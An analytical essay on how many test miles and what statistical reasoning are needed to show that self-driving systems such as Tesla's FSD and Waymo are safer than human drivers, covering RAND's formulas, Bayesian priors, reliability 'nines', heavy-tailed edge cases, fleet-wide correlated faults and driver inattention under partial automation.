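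RAND's remaining question was how many miles would show that a system is better than human drivers. With *H* for the human rate and λ for the rate that the developer expects of its system:

*n* = λ × ((*z*₁ + *z*₂) / (*H* − λ))²

Here *z*₁ is 1.645, which sets the confidence level at 95% and limits the risk of approving a system that is no better than human drivers. The value of *z*₂ is 0.842, which sets the power, the chance that a better system passes the test, at 80%. A system with 20% fewer deaths than human drivers needs 11 billion miles to reach that power. If the developer ignores power and sets *z*₂ to zero, the system needs only 5 billion miles but has a 50% chance of passing.

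The table gives RAND's results for deaths, reported injuries and reported crashes. The times in brackets are for a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

| What the developer wants to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Injuries (77) | Crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than this, with no failures | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
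| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| Rate 20% better than human drivers | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

Statistical power also explains why requiring zero failures is a poor way to test a good system. If the test requires 686,000 miles without a minor collision, a system that only matches Tesla's figure for human drivers will pass 5% of the time, as intended. But a system twice as safe as people will pass only 22% of the time, and even one ten times as safe will fail about a quarter of the time. A longer test that allows a few failures would pass good systems more often without being any less strict with bad ones.

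Kalra and Paddock observe that as these vehicles improve, their performance gets harder to measure, because statistical information comes from failures and a better system has fewer of them per mile. Halving the failure rate doubles the distance needed to measure it. A larger advantage over human drivers takes fewer miles to prove, because the gap between *H* and λ is wider. Proving that a system has 5% fewer deaths than human drivers takes 215 billion miles, which they call "almost ludicrous". By RAND's formula, proving that a system halves deaths takes about 1.1 billion miles, a tenth of the distance for a 20% improvement.

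### Replies to RAND

RAND concluded that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" before release and need other methods. The statistical part of that conclusion has held up fairly well, although fleets have grown far beyond 100 cars. Kothari reports that Waymo took ten years to drive its first 10 million autonomous miles and one more year to drive the next 10 million. Waymo has now covered about as many driverless miles as RAND's 275 million, which were supposed to justify release, but it drove most of them after release, with paying passengers on board.

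Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, argues that RAND, Volvo and the driver-assistance supplier Mobileye all assumed a normal distribution (the bell curve), which is inaccurate when crashes are few. Using an exact method for zero to ten fatal crashes, Young finds that fleets in California, the US and China typically need only millions of miles, while a fleet in Sweden needs 1.9 billion because human drivers there are so safe.

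Young is right about the bell curve. RAND's formula gives 177 million miles for a system with 80% fewer deaths than human drivers, which is impossible because even a run with no deaths needs 275 million. But in this case, correcting the error raises the required mileage. Young's method is slightly more lenient than the rule of three. With no deaths, it replaces the 3 with about 2.3, so at RAND's human death rate a fleet would still need roughly 210 million miles. "Millions" can therefore mean hundreds of millions. Most of the remaining disagreement is about what the developer has to prove. Young's target is a system with almost no fatal crashes, while RAND's headline figure of 11 billion miles is for one only modestly better than human drivers.

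RAND also notes that testing would take fewer miles if society were willing to accept a system that might be slightly worse than human drivers, because the developer would only need to test whether it is much worse.

The human benchmark is a bigger problem than the choice of distribution. Kalra and Paddock treat it as known, and admit that this is generous. Police never hear about many crashes, and the death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. The failure-free run would have to be 294 million miles long at the estimated early-2026 rate of 1.02. Koopman (2025) adds, in a post to a mailing list for system-safety engineers titled *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, that companies have an incentive to pick a baseline that makes their cars look good. For example, they can count only crashes that were mostly their car's fault, or compare driving in low-risk conditions with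 an average that includes high-risk ones.

### Independent failures and constant conditions

All these formulas treat failures as a Poisson process, the standard model for rare events that occur at random. ISO 21448, the international standard on hazards from systems that work as designed but misjudge a situation, uses the same model in a worked example for automatic emergency braking. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) explains that the model assumes two failures practically never happen at once, the expected number of failures grows in proportion to the distance, and each failure is independent of the others. It also notes that there is no widely accepted agreement on how much testing a driving system needs.

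Failures are unlikely to be independent in a fleet where every car runs the same software. If one car mishandles a new road layout, the next hundred probably will too, so failures can come in batches. Failure-free miles can also be correlated. A robotaxi's thousandth trip past the same junction adds little to the evidence from the first few hundred, and shows almost nothing about junctions elsewhere.

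Tesla tests the Poisson assumption in its European dashboard. In a Poisson process, the variance of the daily number of collisions should equal the mean. For minor collisions of manually driven Teslas on North American highways, the mean was 31.4 a day and the variance 92.6, nearly three times as high, so some days were clearly riskier than others. For FSD on highways, the mean was 1.59 and the variance 1.85, a ratio of 1.17, and Tesla finds no problem. But the test could hardly have detected one, because the daily counts are so small that day-to-day swings in risk as large as those among the manual drivers would raise the ratio for FSD to only about 1.1.

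Driving conditions vary even more than days do. A system that never fails on a dry road but fails once per 100 miles in heavy rain will average one failure per 2,000 miles if 5% of ordinary driving is in heavy rain. A company that tests it for 10,000 dry miles will get a perfect record and calculate an upper bound of one failure per 3,300 miles. The calculation is correct for dry roads, but the bound understates the failure rate in ordinary driving because the test included no heavy rain.

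Tesla's October report splits its 3.1 million driverless miles by condition and city, so the rule of three can be applied to each part. For all the miles together, the upper bound on injury crashes that count under Tesla's rule is one per million miles. The bound is one per 288,000 miles for the 862,000 miles driven at night, and one per 38,000 for the 113,000 miles driven in rain. Two thirds of the total miles were in Austin and only 46,000 were in Miami, where the bound is one per 15,000. Nothing suggests that the robotaxis are dangerous in Miami or in the rain, but applying the bound from all 3.1 million miles to either requires assuming that driving there, or in the rain, is much like driving in dry Austin.

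The rule of three also works only if failures are recorded. One table in the European dashboard lists no minor collisions over about 160 million miles in North America for older Teslas without active safety features. Tesla explains elsewhere in the dashboard that these cars do not log minor collisions. Applying the rule of three to that zero would give a rate of less than one minor collision per 50 million miles, which is implausibly low for human drivers.

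### What a software update does to the evidence

The assumption that the system stays the same causes driving companies the most trouble. Koopman notes that each software update can invalidate the experience gathered before it, and updates may come weekly. A regression like the one with traffic lights in Musk's demonstration may not show up until the new version has driven a long way.

On the strictest view, miles driven on earlier releases don't count as evidence for a new one. Tesla's robotaxis added about 620,000 unsupervised miles in the six weeks before 3 September, or roughly 103,000 a week. With a new release every week, no version could have supported a bound better than about one failure per 34,000 miles. Even with one release every six weeks, the bound would have been about one per 207,000 miles, just short of Tesla's figure for minor collisions by human drivers. A larger fleet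 solves this problem for minor collisions, but for fatal crashes it would have to drive 275 million miles without a death between releases.

Discarding all the miles driven on earlier releases is probably too strict, because most updates change only part of a system's behaviour. Those miles can instead be given less weight. If each release covers *N* miles and a fraction *w* of the earlier evidence carries over each time, the effective total can never exceed *N* / (1 − *w*). However many years a company drives, that limit is twice the miles of a single release if half the evidence carries over, and ten times if 90% does. Choosing *w* takes engineering judgement, and *w* should be low after a big change. Teslarati reports that Tesla has described version 15 as a new architecture with roughly ten times as many parameters as earlier builds. Miles from those builds are weak evidence about version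 15, even if the sensors and streets are the same.

After a crash, engineers correct the cause and may feel entitled to strike the crash from the record, since it "can't happen again". Keeping the earlier miles while deleting the crash is cheating. Restarting the count at zero makes each attempt fair, but engineers can keep trying until one succeeds. Even if the fixes never improve a system that has a minor collision once per 229,000 miles, it will complete a stretch of 686,000 miles without a collision after about 4.4 million miles on average.

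### What prior belief can add

So far the only evidence considered has been the miles driven. Engineers usually know more than that about a system, because they designed it, reviewed it and tested its parts. Bayesian statistics can include this knowledge. The assessor writes down how likely each failure rate seemed before the drive (the prior), multiplies that by the probability of the drive's outcome if that rate were the true one, and rescales the results so that they add up to 100%.

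If every rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the result after *n* clean miles is a 95% probability that the true rate is below 3/*n*. This is the rule of three again, but now it can be read in the way that people wanted to read it all along. The same prior also gives a simple forecast:

chance that the next *m* miles are clean = *n* / (*n* + *m*)

After 380,000 miles without a failure, the chance of driving another 380,000 without one is therefore 50%. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini concluded in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that, in general, a software system that has run for some period without a failure has only an even chance of doing so for the same period again.

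A more optimistic prior gives a more favourable forecast, and in the simplest models it has the same effect as extra clean miles. An assessor who has watched one million clean miles and wants to claim that a system matches the human death rate needs a prior equivalent to another 274 million. By Littlewood and Strigini's argument, the conclusion then comes almost entirely from what the assessor believed at the start, and a sceptic with a different prior has no reason to accept it.

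Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA reached a similar conclusion about aircraft in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Software that keeps an airliner in the air might have to fail less than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this takes three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years on one computer. Running several independently written programs side by side would reduce the testing needed only if their small failure probabilities could be multiplied together, which requires that the programs fail independently. But different programmers can make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, and proving independence takes about as much testing as this method was meant to avoid. Driving is less demanding, but at 30 miles per hour, American drivers have about one death per three million hours,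 which is still far too rare to measure by testing before release.

Later researchers tried to reduce the influence of the prior. Zhao, Robu, Flynn and colleagues applied one such method, conservative Bayesian inference, to self-driving cars in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019). The assessor does not have to state a belief about every possible failure rate. In a simple version, one number is enough: the probability θ (theta) that the system meets some ambitious engineering goal *g*. The method then uses whichever full prior fits that number and is least favourable to the system. After *n* clean miles, the assessor's confidence that the rate is no worse than a required level *p* is at least:

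θe^(−gn) / (θe^(−gn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn))

The table shows how many failure-free miles are needed for 95% confidence if the engineering goal is ten times better than the required level. The required levels are Tesla's figure for minor collisions by human drivers and RAND's death rate for human driving.

| Initial confidence that the system meets the goal | No worse than people for minor collisions | No worse than people for deaths |
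|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 million miles | 524 million miles |
| 50% | 749,000 | 300 million |
| 90% | 190,000 | 76 million |
| Rule of three, for comparison | 686,000 | 275 million |

An assessor who starts undecided needs slightly more miles than under the rule of three, because the method makes the most pessimistic assumption about anything the assessor has not specified. Starting 90% confident that the system meets the target cuts the distance by nearly three quarters. That makes a claim about minor collisions easy to support, but a claim about deaths still requires 76 million failure-free miles. The assessor also has to justify the 90% with other evidence, such as simulation. An assessor who started at 95% would not need to drive at all, because they would already have the confidence the test is meant to establish.

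## How nines of reliability translate into harm across a fleet

Even a company that has measured its system's failure rate perfectly cannot tell from that number how many people the system will hurt. It also needs to know how far its cars will drive and what tends to happen after a failure:

expected harm = failure rate × miles driven × chance that a failure causes harm

Engineers work mainly on the failure rate, while managers set the mileage when they decide how many cars get the software. How much harm a failure causes depends on whether a supervising driver steps in, whether anyone is in the way, and how well the car protects the people inside it.

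### A day's driving by 1.7 million cars

If each of Tesla's 1.7 million paying FSD customers drives 30 miles a day, together they cover 51 million miles a day. The table shows how many critical failures that distance would produce at different failure rates, and how long a single owner would go between failures on average.

| One critical failure per | Nines per mile | Whole fleet | One owner |
|---|---|---|---|
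| 100 miles | 2 | 510,000 a day | Every 3 days |
| 1,000 miles | 3 | 51,000 a day | Every month |
| 10,000 miles | 4 | 5,100 a day | Every 11 months |
| 100,000 miles | 5 | 510 a day | Every 9 years |
| 1 million miles | 6 | 51 a day | Every 91 years |
| 10 million miles | 7 | 5 a day | Every 900 years |
| 100 million miles | 8 | One every two days | Every 9,000 years |

The table counts failures before any human correction. Supervising drivers catch many of them, so there would be fewer crashes than failures. The table also assumes that FSD does all the driving. If owners use it for only a third of their miles, every daily count falls by two thirds.

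One owner's experience is a poor guide to the fleet. At one critical failure per 100,000 miles, many owners would sell the car without ever seeing one and could honestly recommend the system to friends, while a fleet of 1.7 million cars would have 510 a day. Futurism quotes an earlier claim by Musk that interventions happen only "every 10,000 miles". That is about one intervention a year for a typical owner and 5,100 a day for the fleet, though not all of them would involve critical failures.

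If a driverless fleet of the same size had one critical failure per million miles, and each failure led to a police-reported crash of average severity, the fleet would cause 51 crashes a day. NHTSA's figures for 2024 work out to one death per 157 police-reported crashes and 39 people injured per 100, so the fleet would injure about 20 people a day and kill someone roughly every three days. Human drivers covering the same distance at 2024 rates would injure about 38 people a day and kill someone every 40 hours. This comparison does not settle whether the margin is large enough to justify a release.

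Each car Tesla adds to its robotaxi service raises the chance that the service will have a collision (Fortune, 2025), but it doesn't change the risk to any one passenger. If the robotaxi replaces a worse human driver, total harm on the road falls.

Fleet size still matters a lot to a company deciding whether to release. Kimbal Musk, a Tesla board member, recently put the robotaxi fleet at 700 cars in Austin and about 1,000 in Dallas, according to Teslarati. Together, that is a thousandth of the number of FSD customers. If each robotaxi drove 150 miles a day, a rate of one per million miles would mean one critical failure every four days instead of 51 a day. A pilot program can go well for months with software that would cause daily crashes after a wide release.

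In October 2025, Musk told investors that Tesla aimed to be "paranoid" about deploying robotaxis because "even one accident will be front page headline news worldwide", according to AlphaStreet's *Tesla Inc (TSLA) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). A few dozen cars might avoid accidents altogether, but a fleet of 1.7 million cannot. At the crash rate of other American vehicles, a fleet that size would be in about 170 police-reported crashes a day, including those that other drivers caused.

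### The unit behind the nines

Russell Ong, who manages products at the data-labelling company iMerit, told Tech Brew (2026) that many executives would be comfortable if the bar for self-driving were 99.9%, but that carmakers have learned it is "closer to 99.997%". That is one failure in about 33,000, but the quotation doesn't give the unit. If Ong meant miles, the fleet in the table would have 1,530 failures a day. If he meant ten-mile trips, it would have 153. If he meant decisions, at 100 per mile, it would have 153,000. The same percentage can therefore correspond to daily failure counts that differ by a factor of 1,000.

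Converting between units only takes a logarithm, as long as failures are rare:

nines per trip = nines per mile − log₁₀(miles per trip)

nines per decision = nines per mile + log₁₀(decisions per mile)

Kalra and Paddock write the human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles as a reliability of 99.9999989% per mile, which is just under eight nines. Here is the same rate in other units, with a driver who covers 30 miles a day:

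| Unit | Chance of a death | Nines |
|---|---|---|
| One decision, at 100 per mile | 1 in 9.2 billion | 10.0 |
| One mile | 1 in 92 million | 8.0 |
| One ten-mile trip | 1 in 9.2 million | 7.0 |
| One year of driving | 1 in 8,400 | 3.9 |
| Sixty years of driving | 1 in 140 | 2.1 |
| One day of driving by 1.7 million cars | 43% | 0.4 |

The figure of 100 decisions per mile comes from Alyssa Vance's 2022 post *Humans are very reliable agents*, which uses it to argue that people are far more reliable than machine-learning systems. Vance prints the result with eleven nines, which is one too many. One commenter objected that drivers do not make 100 life-or-death decisions per mile, because they can correct most wrong decisions with another decision. That seems right, and it makes decisions a poor unit for safety claims. Nobody can observe how many decisions a driver makes, and assuming 1,000 per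 mile instead of 100 adds a nine to the reliability figure even if people drive no better.

Vance also compares the ten nines with a text-generation model that was 99.997% reliable, and finds that their failure rates differ by about five orders of magnitude. The size of this gap depends on treating one generated text as equivalent to one driving decision, but people rarely cause fatal crashes whichever unit is used.

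The kind of event counted affects the number of nines as much as the unit does. American drivers have 2.2 more nines per mile for deaths than for police-reported crashes, because there is about one death for every 157 such crashes. Another commenter on Vance's post pointed out that road and vehicle engineers deserve some of the credit for human drivers' reliability. A self-driving car benefits from the same guard rails and airbags, so its developer doesn't have to achieve those 2.2 nines through better driving. Comparing a system's critical failures with deaths from human driving sets the wrong target, because most critical failures wouldn't kill anyone even if they caused a crash.

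### The march of nines

In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Karpathy described getting from a demonstration to a product as a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time is the first nine. A product needs a second, third, fourth and fifth, and "every single nine is the same amount of work". He thought Tesla had gone through two or three nines in his five years there and had more to go.

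Karpathy doesn't say whether his 90% is per mile or per drive, but he presumably means whole drives. If a car completes a 20-mile demonstration nine times in ten, it fails about once per 190 miles, which is 2.3 nines of reliability per mile. It would need about 3.4 more nines to match the human rate of police-reported crashes, which would take six to nine years at Tesla's pace under Karpathy.

It is plausible that each nine takes equal work, but there is little evidence for it. Karpathy was recalling his own experience and said he wasn't sure how many nines it had been. Vance had made the same claim in 2022, calling each nine "another unit of engineering effort", also without data. Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of Wired magazine, writes in The Technium's *The March of Nines* that some technologists told him each nine can take ten times the effort of the one before. Under that rule, the next nine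 always takes more effort than all the earlier ones combined, so a company with steady funding would soon make little progress.

Kelly says only that each nine takes at least as much work as the last. This is because, he says, a company can't reach the next nine by doing more of what it already does. It has to find a new method or reorganise, and people resist this because the current method is working so well. He expects Waymo to need at least another decade and another $25 billion, about what it has spent so far, before one person can look after 100,000 cars. If each nine takes equal work, this forecast implies that Waymo has roughly as many nines left to gain as it already has, but Kelly gives no count of nines to check this against.

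Some of this disagreement comes from measuring different things. The engineering hours needed for each nine might stay constant while other requirements grow. The required test mileage certainly grows, because by the rule of three each further nine takes ten times as many failure-free miles to demonstrate. Tesla's paying FSD customers increased by 67% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. If that growth continued, the fleet would take about four and a half years to reach ten times its present daily mileage. So even if engineers could add a nine every two years, Tesla would have trouble demonstrating each one that quickly.

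### Tesla's 25-fold gain

Tesla claims that version 15 improves the critical intervention rate 25-fold, which would be a gain of 1.4 nines (log₁₀ 25 ≈ 1.4). At Karpathy's pace, that is 2 to 3.5 years of progress in one release. Such a jump would fit Kelly's view that nines come from new methods. According to the release notes that Teslarati reproduced, Tesla trained the vision component behind the gain on millions of internet videos and also uses it in its humanoid robot. Even if each nine takes the same amount of work, progress may be uneven from one release to the next, because the work for a redesign may have started years earlier.

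Nobody outside Tesla can tell what the gain means for the fleet without knowing the starting rate. Across 1.7 million cars, it could mean a drop from 5,100 critical interventions a day to 204, or from 510,000 to 20,400.

Tesla's release notes refer to the critical intervention *rate*, but in its announcement on X, Tesla promised "25x better handling of safety critical cases". The second wording could describe results on a set of difficult situations that Tesla already knew about. Suppose half of the critical interventions on the road come from situations like those, and half from situations that nobody thought to include. A 25-fold improvement on the first half alone would cut total interventions by only 48%, a gain of 0.3 nines instead of 1.4.

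### Rare situations and heavy tails

Two systems can have the same failure rate even though one is easy to fix and the other almost impossible. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), by Carnegie Mellon University engineer Philip Koopman, gives an example in which two cars each meet an unsafe "surprise" once per million miles. The first car faces 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles. The second faces 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. The developers test both cars for a billion miles and fix whatever goes wrong.

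The first car meets each kind of surprise about ten times, and with luck its developer fixes them all. The second car meets only 1% of the kinds, so after a billion miles of testing it still has a surprise every 1.01 million miles. If each kind turns up at a rate *r* per mile, and the developer fixes it perfectly after one sighting, the failure rate that remains after *n* miles is:

remaining rate = original rate × e^(−*rn*)

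For the first car, *rn* is 10, which leaves one surprise per 22 billion miles, an improvement of more than four nines. For the second car, *rn* is 0.01, so the rate of surprises barely changes.

A billion test miles seemed absurd in 2018, when Koopman compared it to driving every road in the world there and back about 25 times. On the assumptions used earlier, Tesla's customers would drive that far in 20 days. But the second car would need much more. After 100 billion miles, or nearly five and a half years of driving by the whole fleet, it would still have a surprise every 2.7 million miles, which is less than half a nine better than at the start.

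A distribution is heavy-tailed when it includes so many kinds of rare event that their combined probability is large. Koopman argued in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that if real surprises follow such a distribution, fixing the failures found by driving might never make a car acceptably safe. The car would also need to detect when it has met something new, and stay safe.

Nobody has counted the kinds of surprise on real roads, and Koopman's own slide has a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". Some indirect evidence supports him. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, found that a power law describes variation in the behaviour of both human-driven and automated cars, especially at the extremes. Extreme events become rarer much more slowly under a power law than under a bell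 curve. However, this finding is about how cars behave and doesn't measure how many different situations they meet.

Many surprises are new combinations of ordinary things. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* gives the example of a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross and then go. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". A training set could include thousands of pedestrians, poles and stop signs but no examples of this distinction. Ten features that are each either present or absent allow 1,024 combinations, so a long tail of rare situations is plausible.

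Heavy tails also make each nine harder to gain by collecting data. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Driving The Long Tail*, start from the observation that a neural network's error falls roughly in proportion to *n*^(−α), where *n* is the amount of training data and α is usually below 0.1. Even with α at 0.1, cutting the error tenfold takes 10 billion times as much data, and cutting it from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million takes 10⁴⁰ times as much. They trace the small α to the tail. If the *i*-th most common situation has a probability proportional to *i*^(−β), with β greater than 1, their analysis gives:

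α = (β − 1) / 2β

For β = 1.25, α is 0.1. Mobileye's *Why learning from data gets harder in the tail* identifies a second cause, noise in the training signal. Many situations have several correct responses, but a recording of a human driver contains only one. Removing the noise would help, but with the same β, a developer who could fix every situation perfectly after one sighting would still need about 100,000 times as many miles for each additional nine.

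The two men run Mobileye and are promoting its tool for finding and generating rare scenarios, so they have a reason to make plain data collection look hopeless. Their calculation also uses a training measure of error, not a crash rate, and 10⁴⁰ should not be read as a forecast. Still, the calculation makes it hard to believe that recording more ordinary driving could add each nine with the same amount of work. Engineers would have to look for the situations in which the system fails, as Mobileye's tool is meant to do and as Tesla can do by searching its customers' drives.

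A good average failure rate can also hide a situation that the system gets wrong every time. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give the example of a motorcyclist lying in the road after a fall. If the system encounters such a scene once per 50 million miles and always fails, the scene adds only one failure per 50 million miles to the average, but across Tesla's fleet that failure would happen about once a day.

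### When every car has the same fault

Cars running the same software share the same weaknesses, while those of human drivers vary from person to person. One driver is impatient, another can't see well at night, and a third has never driven on ice.

Tech Brew reports, for example, that Waymo's cars have had trouble with school buses. American drivers generally have to stop when a school bus puts out its stop sign to let children cross. Tech Brew considers this situation too common to be an edge case, but Koopman would still call it one, since he defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data, however often it occurs on the road. A school district tried to help Waymo train its cars to stop for the buses, but it didn't work, according to a March 2026 Wired report that Koopman cites. The police can take away one person's licence for repeatedly driving past stopped school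 buses, but Waymo's fault was in software that drives cars all over the country.

Shared software should make faults easier to remove, because a single update can correct every car overnight, whereas what one human driver learns improves only that person's driving. The school-bus case is worrying because the correction failed. Koopman suspects end-to-end learning is partly responsible, though he admits the cause is still unclear. In an end-to-end system, one network learns to turn camera images into driving, so engineers may struggle to find which training examples will correct a fault. Tesla describes version 15 as an upgrade to "every part of the end-to-end driving network", so its faults could be similarly hard to correct.

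Sharing a fault doesn't change the expected harm, because the formula at the start of this section works whether or not failures are independent. It changes how the harm is distributed over time. A fleet that averages 51 independent critical failures a day will have between 37 and 65 on most days. Another fleet could have none for 364 days and then 18,600 on one day, when a rare condition sets off the same fault in thousands of cars. The yearly totals are the same, but hospitals and tow trucks could cope with the first fleet far more easily. In general, if failures arrive in batches of *b* cars, and the batches are independent of each other:

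variance of the daily count = *b* × average daily count

If failures occur in batches of 100 instead of independently, the standard deviation of the daily count for a fleet averaging 51 failures a day rises from 7 to 71. A quiet month is then weak evidence that the average is low.

Driverless taxis can request help from remote staff when their software can't handle a situation. A company might have enough staff for an ordinary evening but too few when a power cut leaves hundreds of cars needing help at once. A problem that would be harmless in one car can then become dangerous, because all the cars rely on the same staff. Koopman urges companies to plan for such surges, and for hurricanes and earthquakes, before they happen.

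One way to limit the harm is to investigate every near miss and fix its cause before a similar situation leads to a crash. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, say this could be a safety argument, but it would have to deal with "correlated activation of edge cases". Part of the difficulty is that a fleet driving 51 million miles a day meets a once-per-million-miles situation 357 times in a week. If a fix takes a week, the fleet meets the situation 356 more times after the first near miss, and each time it could crash.

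Releasing new software to a small group before the whole fleet limits the harm from fairly common faults. Teslarati notes that early versions of major FSD releases are usually rough, so Tesla gives them to early-access members first. Suppose 1% of the fleet gets an update that raises the rate of critical failures from one per million miles to one per 100,000. Those 17,000 cars would have about ten failures in two days instead of one, and Tesla could stop the release. If all 1.7 million cars got the update at once, they would have about 1,020 failures in the same two days.

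The method works much less well for the rarest failures. If the update raises the rate of critical failures from one per 100 million miles to one per 10 million, the early group will take about 20 days on average to have one, and a single failure is weak evidence that the rate has risen. After a wide release, the same fault would cause five critical failures a day.

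## How a supervising driver changes the failure rate that is acceptable

The daily counts for Tesla's fleet assumed that nobody corrected the failures. In practice, every customer's car has a driver who should be watching. Let *m* be the probability that this driver misses a critical failure or reacts too late. The harm from a supervised fleet is then:

expected harm = failure rate × miles driven × *m* × chance that an uncorrected failure causes harm

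A company can lower the failure rate by improving its software, but harm falls in proportion only if *m*, the share of failures the driver doesn't catch, stays the same. It may rise, because a driver has much less reason to keep watching a car that has driven flawlessly for months than one that does something alarming twice a week.

### How a better system can be more dangerous

In a made-up example, a system has one critical failure per 100 miles, and its nervous driver misses only one failure in 1,000 (*m* = 0.1%). Uncorrected failures then happen once per 100,000 miles. The company improves the software tenfold, to one failure per 1,000 miles. The driver relaxes and now misses one failure in 50 (*m* = 2%), so uncorrected failures happen once per 50,000 miles, making the car twice as dangerous despite the better software. In a fleet of 1.7 million cars driving 30 miles a day each, uncorrected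 failures would rise from 510 to 1,020 a day.

This happens only if *m* rises by a larger factor than the failure rate falls. Here *m* rose 20-fold while the failure rate fell tenfold. If *m* had risen fivefold, to 0.5%, uncorrected failures would have halved. Because *m* cannot exceed 100%, a system that fails less than once per 100,000 miles is safer than the first one even if its driver is asleep. The dangerous range is in the middle, where failures are rare enough that the driver gets bored but the software still needs supervision.

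In nines, the contributions of the software and the driver simply add up:

nines of car and driver together = nines of the system − log₁₀(*m*)

The first system fails about once every 100 miles, and its driver misses about one in 1,000 of those failures, which leaves one uncaught failure about every 100,000 miles. The second system fails only about once every 1,000 miles, but its driver misses about one failure in 50, so an uncaught failure happens about every 50,000 miles.

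By the harm formula, the acceptable failure rate with a given driver is the target rate divided by *m*. In the table, the target is one crash per 300,000 miles, which is roughly how often the average American vehicle is in a police-reported crash, and every uncorrected failure is assumed to cause a crash.

| Failures that the driver misses | Miles the system must average between critical failures |
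|---|---|
| 0.1% | 300 |
| 1% | 3,000 |
| 2% | 6,000 |
| 10% | 30,000 |
| 100% (driver asleep or absent) | 300,000 |

Even these distances are somewhat lenient, because the target includes crashes that other drivers cause, and a supervised car will have those too. The spread matters more than the exact values, because it shows that nobody can judge whether a Level 2 system fails too often without some estimate of *m*.

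A driver who is attentive for most of a drive can still have a high *m*. Suppose someone misses 0.1% of failures while watching the road and half of them while looking at a phone. If they look at the phone for 4% of the drive, *m* is about 2.1%, and nearly all the missed failures happen during that 4%.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Psychologists described the problem long before cars could steer themselves. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers of industrial plants and flight decks automate the normal work and leave a person to watch for anything abnormal. Laboratory studies had shown that after about half an hour, even a highly motivated person can no longer keep their attention on a display where very little happens. Bainbridge concluded that people cannot monitor for unlikely faults, so automatic alarms have to do it.

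The supervising driver also has to take over when something goes wrong. Manual skills fade without use, but an emergency tends to require more skill than normal operation. Plant operators who worked by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, while a driver who looks up from a phone may have three seconds to understand the situation. Bainbridge's last irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely require manual intervention, may require the greatest investment in operator training. Strauch (2017), a retired accident investigator, found that the problems Bainbridge described remained unresolved more than three decades later.

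However, a road is more interesting than a control panel, and drivers have a strong personal reason not to crash, so the theory needs to be tested on people in cars.

### What drivers do when the car steers

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AgeLab published two such tests in September 2024. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes a study in which 14 people new to partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. They used Autopilot, Tesla's simpler Level 2 system, which keeps the car in its lane and controls its speed. At the time, Autopilot checked drivers' attention only by sensing small turning forces on the steering wheel.

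Over about 12,000 miles, the drivers triggered 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of initial reminders rose by 26%, while the rate of escalated warnings fell by 64%, because the drivers had learned to nudge the wheel before a reminder escalated. Around the time of the warnings, they also looked away, did other things and took both hands off the wheel more often than at the start.

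The number of warnings overstates how inattentive the drivers were, because they had at least one hand on the wheel in about half the cases. Autopilot locked a driver out for leaving a warning unanswered too long only 16 times, and 12 of those lockouts involved the same person. If real customers vary as much, a small minority could be responsible for most of the system failures that drivers miss.

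The other test, *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), studied 29 drivers around Boston who each had a Volvo S90 for four weeks. Volvo's Pilot Assist steers and controls speed but requires hands on the wheel. Analysts used video to work out how much of their highway time the drivers spent on tasks that needed their eyes and a hand, such as eating or using a phone. Volvo's software changed twice during the project. Group A drove before the changes, group B between them and group C after both.

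| Share of time distracted | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| Group B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| Group C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% |

Groups A and B began by paying more attention with Pilot Assist than without it, but two weeks later they were more than three times as distracted with it as at the start. Group C was distracted for about a third of its Pilot Assist time from the start and hardly changed. The IIHS summary says that all three groups were distracted more often with Pilot Assist than without it, but for groups A and B that is true only of the last two weeks. Weighted by hours, the paper's figures show that both groups were distracted for about 11% of their time with Pilot Assist over the whole month, compared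 with 14% and 12% when they drove manually.

The rise in groups A and B is also based on very little driving. In the last two weeks, the ten drivers in group B used Pilot Assist for a combined 0.6 hours, so their 24.7% distraction rate amounts to about nine minutes. Group A used it for one hour, and its rise in total distraction was not statistically significant.

Group C provided 26 hours of driving with Pilot Assist, far more than the other two groups. Its data are the study's best evidence that heavy users of such a system are often distracted, but not that they become more distracted over a month. However, the researchers had recruited group C for heavier highway use, and its training stressed the system's benefits, while the earlier training had stressed its limits. Either could explain some of the difference between the groups.

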